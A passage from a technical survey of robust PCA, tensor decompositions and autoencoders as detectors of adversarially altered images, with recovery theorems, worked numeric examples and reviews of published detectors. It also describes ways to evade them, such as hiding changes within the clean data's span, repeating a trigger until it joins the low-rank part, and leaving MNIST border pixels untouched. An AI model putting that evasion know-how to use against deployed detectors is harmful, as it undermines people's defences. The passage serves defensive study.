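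The errors can have any size, since the proof uses only their signs. The signs are slightly restricted because they must come from a pattern fixed before the corrupted positions are drawn. Candès and colleagues remark that their analysis also covers the worst possible signs, but only if the rank stays bounded as the table grows. They also prove that if the pursuit splits a table correctly, it will still do so after some of the corrupted entries are restored to their true values.

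For security, the theorem's most important assumption is that the corrupted positions are random. The corrupted entries can take any values, but recovery is guaranteed only with high probability over the random choice of positions. An attacker who picks the positions can choose one of the rare sets for which recovery fails, such as a complete row.

### Errors in chosen positions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues make no assumption about chance. They prove that the convex program recovers both parts whenever $\xi(L)\,d(S)$ is below 1/6, for a range of weights. A simpler version of the condition, for square tables, uses the largest number of corrupted entries in any row or column:

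$$(\text{most errors in a row or column})\times\operatorname{inc}(L)<\tfrac1{12}$$

Here $\operatorname{inc}(L)$ is the length of the longest row of $U$ or $V$, which is at least $\sqrt{r/n}$. The cap applies to every row and column rather than to the total number of errors, because ten errors that are easy to separate when scattered over a table may look like a pattern when they all fall in one short row.

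The condition allows errors in any positions, so it permits few of them. In a 1,000 by 1,000 table, it permits two errors per row and column at rank one and none at rank ten. In general, it covers a single corrupted entry only if the side of the table is more than 144 times the rank. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the 4 by 4 table with the altered corner fails it but the pursuit still splits that table correctly.

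Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, relax the cap considerably. If no entry of $U$ exceeds $\sqrt{c_2/n_1}$ and no entry of $V$ exceeds $\sqrt{c_2/n_2}$, the corruption may fill up to $1/(15\,c_2 r)$ of every row and column. In the best case, $c_2=1$, this is 6.7% at rank one and 0.67% at rank ten. They estimate that dropping the assumption of random positions lowers the tolerated share by roughly a factor of the rank compared with the theorem of Candès and colleagues, and leave open whether other conditions could narrow the difference.

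The guarantee against chosen errors also requires a suitable weight. In the 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank ten with six errors per row and column, the range allowed by the simplified conditions can be as narrow as 0.050 to 0.056, and the standard weight of 0.032 falls below it. A defender who uses the standard weight may therefore have a guarantee against random errors but not against the same number of chosen ones.

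### Whole columns

Outlier Pursuit lets the attacker choose which columns to corrupt and what to write in them. Suppose a fraction $\gamma$ of the columns is corrupt and the clean columns have rank $r$. Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the space of the clean columns exactly, and identifies every corrupted column outside that space, if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

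In this formula, $\mu$ measures only how evenly the patterns recur across the clean columns. The patterns may be concentrated on a few pixels, because the method penalizes only the length of a column.

The limit falls quickly as the rank rises. With $\mu=1$, it is 6.9% of the columns at rank one and 0.74% at rank ten. In a stack of 1,000 images, the theorem doesn't cover even one altered image if the clean images have rank 75 or more.

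Part of this decline is unavoidable. Suppose the columns form $r+1$ groups of equal size, each made up of multiples of a different pattern. Any $r$ of the groups could be the clean data and the remaining one the corruption, so no algorithm can tell which group the attacker wrote. Xu and colleagues note that this ambiguity arises once the corrupted fraction reaches $1/(r+1)$, or 9.1% at rank ten. Their guarantee has the best possible dependence on the rank, but at rank ten it allows only about a twelfth of that fraction.

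The table compares the guarantees for a 1,000 by 1,000 table whose low-rank part is as spread out as possible.

| Result | Who chooses the positions | Covered at rank 1 | Covered at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues | Chance | A fixed share of entries, value not given | The same share, if $\rho_r$ is at least 0.48 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Attacker | 2 entries per row and column | None |
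| Hsu and colleagues | Attacker | 66 entries per row and column | 6 entries per row and column |
| Xu and colleagues | Attacker, whole columns | 69 columns | 7 columns |

### Small changes to every entry

The standard attack moves every entry of one image by 8/255 in a stack of 1,000 images. Errors at random positions would almost never fill a single column like this. The cap of Hsu and colleagues allows at most 204 errors among the column's 3,072 entries, even at rank one.

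Outlier Pursuit covers the attack in theory. Its theorem sets no minimum size for a corruption, so it would identify a column that differs from the clean space by a millionth. But the theorem requires the clean images to have exactly low rank, and those in real collections don't. For noisy data, Xu and colleagues prove only that the result is close to a split with the right columns, and the constant drops from 9/121 to 9/1024. The guarantee then covers one altered image in 1,000 only if the clean images have rank eight or less.

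Hsu and colleagues also bound the error when a small disturbance affects the whole table. Suppose the disturbance is the attack, whose absolute changes add up to 96. With the standard weight and the simplest constants in the theorem, the entries of the computed $S$ may differ from those of the attack-free $S$ by a total of up to 964. Recovery can therefore be stable in this sense and still be useless for detecting the attack, because the bound allows an $S$ that shows the attack, one that doesn't, and one that contains ten times as much unrelated detail.

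Candès and colleagues leave small disturbances of every entry to ordinary PCA, which handles them well when they are independent and Gaussian. An attacker's perturbation is neither, so PCA isn't guaranteed to handle it well.

### Changes within the span of the clean data

The theorem of Xu and colleagues guarantees identification only for corrupted columns that lie outside the space spanned by the clean ones. For example, an attacker might replace the last thermometer readings, 2, 2 and 2, with −2, −2 and −2. Every reading in the column is now wrong, but the column is still a multiple of (1, 1, 1), like the clean columns. The largest entry of $UV^T$ is 0.37, below the standard weight of 0.45 for this table, so principal component pursuit returns an empty $S$. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the room was cold or someone changed the record.

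Corruption that lies within the clean space adds no new direction, so it doesn't harm the estimate of that space. A defender who only wants the main patterns can ignore it, but the decomposition gives no evidence of which columns someone altered this way.

The restriction does limit the attacker. If the clean images span 100 of 3,072 dimensions, he can choose only among combinations of 100 patterns. If the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, about 18% of its length would lie in that space, and a perturbation within it would raise the loss by about 18% as much as an unrestricted one of the same Euclidean length. But a classifier learns from the same kind of images, so we have no reason to expect its gradient to be random relative to their patterns. How much the restriction protects a particular model has to be measured.

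### The same change in every input

Now add 10 to the first row of every column in the 4 by 4 table of ones:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}11&11&11&11\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}10&10&10&10\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The altered table still has rank one, because every column is (11, 1, 1, 1). Its only nonzero singular value is 22.3. With $\lambda=0.5$, the objective is $4+0.5\times40=24$ for the intended split and 22.3 if everything stays in $L$. The largest entry of $UV^T$ is 0.494, so each unit moved to $S$ adds 0.5 to the penalty on $S$ and lowers the nuclear norm of $L$ by at most 0.494. The optimal $S$ is therefore zero, and a detector that measures $S$ would miss the corruption.

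A larger change wouldn't help the defender. If the attacker added a million instead of 10, the largest entry of $UV^T$ would still be below 0.5, and the same holds at the standard weight for a square table of ones of any size. Lowering the weight helps only partly. At $\lambda=0.4$, $S$ receives 8.7 of each added 10, but when $\lambda$ is below 0.25, $S$ receives the whole table, including the clean rows.

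The change doesn't have to appear in every column. Suppose 1,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, are all the same plain grey, and an attacker adds a white 3 by 3 pixel square (27 entries across the three colour channels) to the same corner of some of them. Whether the pursuit puts the square in $S$ or $L$ depends on how its objective changes when a first small amount of the square's brightness moves from $S$ to $L$.

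| Images with the square | Saved in $S$, per unit of brightness | Added to $\|L\|_*$, per unit of brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| 120 | 58.5 | 55.0 |

With 100 altered images, moving the square into the low-rank part doesn't lower the objective, so the square stays in $S$. The move starts to lower the objective between 107 and 108 images, however bright the square is, and still does at 120. A repeated trigger therefore starts to disappear into the low-rank part well before it reaches a majority of the images. Real photographs vary far more than grey squares, so the figure of 107 doesn't carry over to them, but a trigger still becomes one of the regular patterns as it spreads through the data. The person who stood still in the airport film ended up in the background for the same reason.

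### When the attacker can read the algorithm's memory

The theorems so far concern a finished table, but *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (Feng and Woodruff, 2023) studies one that changes while the algorithm reads it. An adversary sends a stream of additions and subtractions to the entries of an $n$ by $n$ table of integers. Before each update, the adversary sees the algorithm's entire memory and all the random bits it has used. The algorithm has too little memory to store the table, and at the end it must decide whether the table is the sum of a part with rank at most $k$ and a part with at most $s$ nonzero entries.

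Their algorithm keeps two short summaries, each a list of weighted sums of the table's entries. From one summary, it computes a candidate $L$ and $S$ with a convex program similar to the pursuit. The other summary is a fingerprint. To make it, the algorithm multiplies the entries, written as one long vector $x$, by a random integer matrix $H$ and keeps only the remainders after division by $q$. The algorithm accepts the candidate if $L$ and $S$ are within their limits and $L+S$ has the same fingerprint as the table. Otherwise, it reports that no such split exists. It needs memory proportional to $nk+s$, up to logarithmic factors. For $n=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $s=7{,}000$, $nk+s$ is 17,000, compared with a million entries in the full table.

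To make the algorithm give a wrong answer, the adversary would need a table that differs from every permitted $L+S$ but shares a fingerprint with one of them. The difference $z$ between the two would be a nonzero vector of fairly small integers with $Hz=0$ after taking remainders. Finding such a vector is the Short Integer Solution problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. Feng and Woodruff assume that no adversary can solve it with more than a negligible chance of success in substantially less than exponential time. Their guarantee therefore holds only against adversaries with limited computing time. Saving memory requires some such assumption, because a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $n^2$ bits just to tell whether a table is all zeros.

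They also assume a random oracle, a long public string of random bits that both sides can read, so that the algorithm doesn't have to store $H$. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) reports that later work removed this assumption for a related problem, estimating how many entries of a vector are nonzero. That work builds the random functions from encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

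An accepted answer certifies that the table has a split within the chosen limits, but not that the data are unaltered. The 4 by 4 table with the altered first row passes with $k=1$ and $s=0$ because it has rank one. The fingerprint also checks only the sum of the two parts, so if a table had a single nonzero entry, it would accept that entry in either $L$ or $S$. The algorithm would also reject some unaltered data, such as a photograph collection with slight noise in every entry, which has no exact split with a small $k$ and $s$. Feng and Woodruff list inputs that are only approximately sparse or low-rank as a problem for future work.

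## From decomposition to alarm: flagging altered test inputs

To build a detector from a decomposition, a defender chooses a matrix to decompose, a score to compute from the result, and a threshold above which the detector flags an input. All three choices affect how often it flags clean inputs. When attacks are rare, this false alarm rate matters more than the share of attacks the detector catches.

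### One image, many images or internal features

The table can be a single greyscale image, with one entry per pixel. The detector can then check each input on its own, but an image has low rank only if its rows and columns resemble each other. In a plain grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with a bright horizontal line across it, all the columns are identical, so the rank is one, and principal component pursuit with the standard weight leaves the line in $L$. If the line runs from corner to corner instead, all 32 of its pixels go into $S$. A single altered pixel on the same background puts only one entry in $S$. A detector that counted nonzero entries would therefore give the untouched diagonal line a score 32 times as high as the tampered image. In photographs, slanted edges, lettering and foliage can cause similar false alarms.

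Tampering can also be too regular to show up in $S$. Suppose an attacker pastes a plain white square onto a black image of 32 by 32 pixels. The pursuit puts the square in $S$ if its sides are at most 5 pixels long, and in $L$ if they are 6 or longer. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, the cutoff is between 14 and 15 pixels, where the square covers less than half a percent of the image. A square with a busy texture has a higher rank and is more likely to end up in $S$.

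Engineers also use this split to find ordinary objects. *RPCANet++* (2025), which uses robust PCA to outline small objects in images, notes that such methods do well when the objects cover a tiny area and have clear outlines against a low-rank background. In infrared target detection, the objects take up less than 0.15% of the image, or at most 75 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. An attacker's sticker could easily be that size, and the sparse part shows only that something differs from the background, not whether it belongs in the scene.

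Each image can instead fill one column of a larger table, as in the airport film. What the images share then counts as regular, so an edge that appears in most of them is no longer an exception, but an image with unusual content is, even if nobody has altered it. Robust PCA also gives no rule for handling inputs that arrive after the split. *Robust, Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy, 2017) uses a neural network to address this.

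The columns can hold internal features, the outputs of one of the classifier's layers, instead of pixels. An attack that hardly changes the pixels must still change some of these outputs, or the label would stay the same. But clean features are often sparse too. Suppose a layer has 500 units, the table covers 1,000 images, and one unit outputs 1 for the five images that show a wheel and 0 for all others. At the standard weight of 0.032, putting these outputs in $S$ adds 0.16 to the objective, while putting them in $L$ adds 2.24 if no other unit follows a similar pattern. The pursuit therefore puts them in $S$, as if the wheels were errors. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) uses internal features without such a split, projecting them onto several random subspaces and checking whether the activations behave consistently across them.

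### Turning the split into a score

The most direct score is the size of $S$, measured as either the number of nonzero entries or the sum of their absolute values. It suits one-pixel attacks and small textured stickers, but it is a poor choice for the standard attack that changes every pixel slightly, because the entrywise pursuit tends to leave such a change in $L$.

A defender can instead learn the space of clean images in advance and measure how far a new image lies from it. This distance also responds to dense changes, but clean images don't lie exactly in the space. Suppose a clean image is 5 units away, and an attacker moves every entry by 8/255, a change of length 1.74. The distance grows to 6.74 only if the change points in the same direction as the image's offset from the space. If the change is at right angles to both the space and that offset, the distance grows only to $\sqrt{5^2+1.74^2}=5.29$.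 In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually nearly at right angles, so a change unrelated to the offset would add little to the distance. If clean images typically lie between 4 and 6 units away, a distance of 5.29 is not unusual.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, Jha, Jang and colleagues detect adversarial examples by their distance from a manifold, a curved surface fitted to the training images. They report that adversarial examples lie farther from the manifold than clean images do, and that the distance grows with the attack's confidence, meaning how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label. Their detector needs neither labels nor examples of attacks. However, the attack they focus on maximises the classifier's error and ignores this distance, so the result concerns oblivious attackers.

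The third option is to classify both $M$ and $L$ and raise an alarm if the labels differ. The alarm then depends on whether removing the sparse part changes the label, not on how large that part is. This turns any purifier, including the tensor methods for images, into a detector. The false positive rate is the share of clean images whose label changes after purification, so if purification lowers accuracy on clean images from 95% to 88%, the rate is at least 7%.

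*Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows that the useful range of ranks can be narrow. The method lowers the rank of each image matrix before classification but does not flag altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, where the full rank is 32, accuracy rose as the rank fell to 16, 12 and then 8, because lower ranks removed more of the attacker's noise. Below 8, accuracy dropped because real content was damaged too. Gu, Yi and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks using Normalizing Filters*, base a detector on a related idea, but they use filters instead of a low-rank part to partly erase the perturbation.

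Another variant, described in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020), runs ordinary PCA on clean images once, then randomly changes a test image along some of the least significant components, leaving the strong ones alone. These small changes are likely to alter the label of an adversarial example that has only just crossed into the wrong class, but not the labels of most clean images. A second version keeps changing the image until the evidence passes an upper or a lower limit, which are set to control both false alarms and missed attacks. The paper reports a high detection rate with few false alarms.

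An attacker could get past this test by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. According to Jha and colleagues, this would move the image farther from the clean data, so combining the two scores could make evasion harder. But their finding comes from attacks that were not designed to keep the image close to the clean data, and an attacker who knew about both tests would try to do so.

### Setting the threshold

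Defenders usually set the threshold by scoring clean images that were not used to build the detector. With 10,000 such images, a threshold at the hundredth-highest score gives a false positive rate of about 1%. For a rate of 0.01%, only one clean image would score above the threshold, so the estimate would depend on a single image. The clean images must also come from the same source as the later inputs. A new camera with a noisier sensor, for example, could raise every score and cause many false alarms.

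Researchers sometimes set thresholds with information that a defender wouldn't have. Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, train a network that gives normal data high scores, and prove that the best threshold in their optimization problem is a quantile of those scores. For the scores 1 to 9 and a quantile of 0.33, the threshold is 3. They set the quantile to the actual share of anomalies in each dataset. A defender doesn't know what share of incoming images an attacker has altered, and that share may change from day to day.

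Even a correctly set threshold can produce too many false alarms to be usable when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and that the detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It misses 10 attacks and raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to check them all.

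| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every attack would add only ten true alarms to each row. Most alarms will be real only if the false positive rate is below 0.01%, and few of the published tests discussed here include enough clean images to measure a rate that low.

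### The PCA detector and the borders of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, proposed an influential early detector. It uses ordinary PCA and doesn't compute a sparse part, but like the methods above it looks for signs of an attack in what the main patterns leave out. First it expresses an image $x$ as a list of coefficients, one for each principal component, and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation on clean data:

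$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}U^Tx$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the components, from strongest to weakest, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their variances. This step, called whitening, gives all components the same typical size on clean images. The detector's score is the variance of the last entries of $z$, which belong to the weakest components.

Whitening helps reveal small changes that would otherwise be lost among the normal differences between images. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 0.3 on clean data and another has 0.001. An attack that moves the image by 0.04 along each changes the first whitened coefficient by 0.13 and the second by 40.

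Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score with the fast gradient sign method and with an iterative attack that takes many smaller steps. They used Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), CIFAR-10 and MNIST (28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits). The last two columns give the area under the ROC curve.

| Images | First component in the score | Fast gradient sign | Iterative attack |
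|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| MNIST | 700th of 784 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They warned that this area is not ideal when clean and adversarial inputs differ greatly in number, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the fraction of alarms that are real. On this second measure, a detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of images that are adversarial, which was 50% in their test. The second measure therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform when attacks are rare either.

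Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by repeating the iterative attack with a penalty that kept the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evasion appeared difficult, but cautioned that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely.

Their scores for MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method were suspiciously high, all more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the border, which are almost always zero because the dataset's creators centred each digit in a larger frame. The weakest components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Whitening divides by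 the square root of that tiny variance, so even a barely visible change at the border produces an enormous score. Typical attacks change the border because they aren't restricted from doing so, but an attacker could avoid these high scores by leaving those pixels unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. This contradicts the area of 0.928 in the table, probably because the attacks differed. Hendrycks and Gimpel used fixed steps and kept an altered image only if the classifier gave the target label a probability above 50%. Carlini and Wagner searched for the nearest adversarial example, which makes smaller changes that are harder to detect. They also produced adversarial examples that change only the strongest components, which leaves the detector's score unchanged. The search by Hendrycks and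 Gimpel therefore failed because their attack was limited, not because the detector was strong.

Moving from pixels to internal features didn't solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner retested a detector that applies PCA to the outputs of successive layers and accepts an image only if the classifier at every layer accepts it. In the originally reported results, the first classifier caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which didn't take the detector into account, it caught 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Because any layer can reject an image, false alarms accumulate, and the full detector flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

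A defender could reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree. If two detectors make independent errors and each catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate, requiring both to agree would catch 81% of attacks with a 0.01% false positive rate. But real detectors seldom make independent errors, since a clean photograph with unusual detail is likely to trigger both.

PCA is still used as a defence, but more recent work often uses it to make the classifier itself harder to fool. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compare ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, whose patterns each use only a few pixels, as a step before classification. They find that accuracy falls more slowly under attack with sparse PCA, both on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, but their system does not flag altered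 inputs. In their review of earlier work, they repeat Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation without mentioning the MNIST borders.

### Replacing the low-rank part with a network

All the linear methods have trouble with simple kinds of variation. A bright dot that can appear anywhere in a row of 32 pixels requires 32 linear patterns, although its position alone describes the image completely. An autoencoder can exploit such a short description, because it is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from them. If both steps are linear and the network minimises squared error, the best autoencoder is equivalent to PCA.

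Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, combine this network with a sparse part. They split the data $X$ into $L_D+S$, where the autoencoder must reconstruct $L_D$ well and $S$ takes the exceptions. With one image per column, their program for finding outlying images is

$$\min_{\theta,S}\ \|L_D-D_\theta(E_\theta(L_D))\|_2+\lambda\sum_j\|S_j\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_D+S=X$$

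where $E_\theta$ compresses, $D_\theta$ reconstructs, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The penalty on $S$ is the one from Outlier Pursuit, but the network replaces the nuclear norm.

Training alternates between the two parts. The algorithm subtracts the current $S$ from the data, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and takes the reconstruction as the new $L_D$. It then puts everything the network failed to reconstruct into $S$ and shrinks its columns as in Outlier Pursuit, with $\lambda$ as the threshold. It flags the images whose columns remain nonzero. The program isn't convex, and Zhou and Paffenroth offer no proof that the algorithm finds the best split. The recovery theorems for robust PCA don't apply either.

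For their main detection test, Zhou and Paffenroth mixed 4,859 images of the digit 4 with 265 images of other digits and trained the robust autoencoder on the mixture without labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.64, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that measures how quickly random cuts separate an item from the rest, reached 0.37. Both figures are best cases, because they used the true labels to choose the setting with the highest F1 score for each method. The autoencoder flagged every image when $\lambda$ was small and none when it was large, so a defender without labels might do much worse.

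An F1 score of 0.64 is also far too low for an alarm meant to detect rare attacks. It could mean, for instance, that the method found 170 of the 265 outliers and wrongly flagged 95 of the fours. That false positive rate, about 2%, would cause nearly 20,000 false alarms among a million inputs.

The outliers in this test were clean images. A well-formed 7 among fours is unusual but unaltered, so it should not set off a tampering alarm. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Paffenroth inverted between 10 and 350 randomly chosen pixels per digit and used the network's compressed features to classify the images. With roughly 80 to 300 inverted pixels, error rates were up to 30% higher with features from an ordinary autoencoder than with features from the robust one. This shows that the sparse part can protect the learned pattern from random damage, but Zhou and Paffenroth didn't test images altered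 to fool a classifier.

The separation matters because an ordinary autoencoder can learn the corruption along with the normal data. *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (2019) notes that outliers sometimes make up as much as 10% of a training set, and that a network trained on them may later reconstruct similar outliers in test data, giving them low anomaly scores. Removing outliers during training helps, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that autoencoders can also perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from anything in the normal data. A linear autoencoder that has learned the thermometer pattern (1, 1, 1) exactly reproduces three readings of 1,000, so an impossible temperature gets a score of zero. Bouman and Heskes found related failures in nonlinear networks in experiments on tables and images.

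Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried a different autoencoder, one that also receives the classifier's output. If an attack makes the classifier read a 4 as a 9, the autoencoder has to reconstruct the image from contradictory information and does so poorly. The average difference between image and reconstruction separated clean from adversarial MNIST digits with an area of 0.962. This score measures the conflict between the label and the content, so the perturbation doesn't have to be sparse. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed no corresponding result for larger colour images.

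### Direct tests on altered images

The simplest design uses robust PCA to split an image or a batch into a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$, then scores $S$. Published tests of this design on adversarial examples are hard to find. Related work uses an autoencoder for $L$, drops $S$, or tests on something easier to detect than an attack.

Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla come close to a direct test. They compare their own method with others, including a robust convolutional autoencoder that uses the same kind of split as Zhou and Paffenroth. One of their datasets contains 1,050 clean images of stop signs and 100 that they altered with a boundary attack, which searches for small changes using only the classifier's decisions. But with 1,050 clean images, a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.1%, so the test is too small to show whether a detector would be usable when attacks are rare.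 The attack also targets the classifier, not the detector.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhances the Robustness of Deep Learning Models Using Robust Sparse PCA*, describe their method as a defence against adversarial images, but tested it on random noise. They took 1,500 images of cars, horses and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and added either Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Noise changed the label in five of the six combinations of class and noise type, and purification restored the correct label in four of those five. In the sixth, the noisy cars were still labelled correctly, but purification lowered the recognition rate from 88% to 11%. Salt-and-pepper noise consists of large errors in random positions, the case robust PCA handles best, so even a better result would be little evidence that the method works against an attacker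 who chooses the pixels. The method also only purifies images, using sparse PCA, and does not flag altered ones.

Adversarial patches would be a more promising target. A patch is a small region, such as a sticker, where the attacker can change the pixels without limit, so the changes are large and confined to a few places. Researchers have built patch detectors with other tools. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) subtracts a wavelet-filtered copy from each image and trains a network to recognise patches in what remains. The filtered copy stands in for the regular content and the residual for $S$, although nothing forces the residual to be sparse. The paper reports that the detector also catches patch attacks much stronger than those in its training set, while two detectors designed for other attacks do not generalise as well.

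*ODDR* (2023) cuts an image into overlapping fragments and uses an isolation forest to find the strangest ones. Where enough of these cluster together, it replaces the surrounding square with a low-rank approximation, which removes much of the detail of an adversarial patch. It outputs the cleaned image rather than an alarm. The isolation forest locates the patch before the low-rank step begins, so that step plays no part in detection. If the method succeeds, that supports low-rank purification but not the use of $S$ as a warning signal.

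## Tensor decompositions and what they do for images

The methods so far work on matrices, which have two indices. A colour image has three, for height, width and colour channel, and a batch of colour images has four. Such an array is a tensor. PCA and principal component pursuit require flattening it into a matrix, but tensor decompositions work on it directly. Several defences for image classifiers use tensor decompositions. Nearly all of these defences purify images instead of flagging them, and none of the ones described below has a sparse part.

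### What flattening loses

In the airport film, each frame became one column of pixels. Shuffling the pixels in the same way in every frame would leave the singular values unchanged, and the pursuit would return the same split with its pixels shuffled in that way. A matrix method therefore can't use the fact that two pixels lie in the same row or belong to the same colour channel.

This matters when the regularity lies within the images. For example, 32 black greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels might each have one full-width white line, at a different height in each image. When the images are the columns of a matrix, no two columns share a white pixel. The matrix has rank 32 and equal singular values, and principal component pursuit with the standard weight moves every line into $S$, although the images are unaltered. In a three-index array of height, width and image, however, every row of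 pixels has constant brightness, so a single pattern across the width describes all the rows.

*TENSORSHIELD* (Entezari, 2020) compares arranging a batch of images as a four-index array of image, width, height and colour with arranging it as a three-index array that stacks the colour channels of all the images. It rejects a third arrangement, which flattens each image into one long list of pixels, because flattening ignores the spatial relationship between pixels. This arrangement would also need a larger rank for a reasonable approximation, which would slow the method down.

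Tensor formats recover only part of the lost information. In their basic form, they use the fact that certain entries share a row, a column or a channel, but not that row 5 is next to row 6, so shuffling the rows in the same way in every image would not affect the quality of the approximation.

### Three ways to write a tensor with fewer numbers

A matrix has one standard notion of rank, but a tensor has several, each tied to a decomposition format. The examples below use a batch of five colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as an array $X$ of size 5 × 32 × 32 × 3 with 15,360 entries. The indices $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ give the image, row, column and colour channel.

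The canonical polyadic (CP) format extends the layers of a matrix directly. Each layer is a product of one list per index:

$$X(i,j,k,l)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r(i)\,b_r(j)\,c_r(k)\,d_r(l)$$

The CP rank is the smallest $R$ that makes the decomposition exact. A layer might represent a horizontal band of reddish light that is strong in two of the images and weak in the others.

The Tucker format chooses a separate number of patterns for each index and adds a small core tensor $G$, which records how strongly each combination of patterns occurs:

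$$X(i,j,k,l)\approx\sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3}\sum_{t=1}^{R_4}G(p,q,s,t)\,A(i,p)\,B(j,q)\,C(k,s)\,D(l,t)$$

A tensor train links the indices in a chain. Each index has its own small core, and neighbouring cores share a summation index:

$$X(i,j,k,l)\approx\sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3}H_1(i,p)\,H_2(p,j,q)\,H_3(q,k,s)\,H_4(s,l)$$

| Format | Ranks in the example | Numbers to store |
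|---|---|---|
| Full array | none | 15,360 |
| CP | 20 | 20 × (5 + 32 + 32 + 3) = 1,440 |
| Tucker | 5, 12, 12, 3 | 2,160 in the core + 802 in the patterns = 2,962 |
| Tensor train | 5, 12, 3 | 25 + 1,920 + 1,152 + 9 = 3,106 |

The same number of parameters can fit one array well and another badly, so these counts don't show which format is best. Ong, Ng and Kuo describe the practical differences in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition*. The layers of a CP decomposition are unique under mild conditions, but finding them can be numerically unstable, and the group's algorithm failed on MNIST for this reason. Tucker patterns are easier to compute but not unique, because one can rotate them and adjust the core to compensate. The core also grows exponentially with the number of indices. With five patterns along each of ten indices,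 it would have nearly 10 million entries, and Ong and colleagues consider the format impractical above five indices. The storage for a tensor train grows only in proportion to the number of indices, but the result depends on their order in the chain.

All three formats usually minimise squared error, so one very large error can distort their patterns as it does in ordinary PCA.

### Tensor robust PCA

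Lu, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis with a New Tensor Nuclear Norm*, give the error a place of its own, as matrix robust PCA does. For an array of size $n_1\times n_2\times n_3$, they solve

$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(n_1,n_2)\,n_3}}$$

The sparse term is again the sum of the absolute values of the entries, but the tensor nuclear norm is new. A discrete Fourier transform along the third index turns the $n_3$ slices of the array into $n_3$ new matrices, and the tensor nuclear norm is the average of their nuclear norms. The corresponding rank, called the tubal rank, is the largest rank among these matrices.

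With two slices, the transform gives their sum and difference. Suppose an image has two colour channels, each a 4 by 4 table of ones, and an attacker adds 10 to every entry in the first row of the first channel. For the unaltered image, the sum of the channels has a nuclear norm of 8 and the difference has 0, so the tensor nuclear norm is 4. The weight on the sparse term is 0.354. Putting the unaltered image in $L$ and the attacker's change in the sparse part gives an objective of 4 + 0.354 × 40 = 18.1, compared with 22.5 if everything stays in $L$, and this split is optimal. The same change to a single 4 by 4 table stayed entirely in the low-rank part, but here it can be separated because the second channel is untouched.

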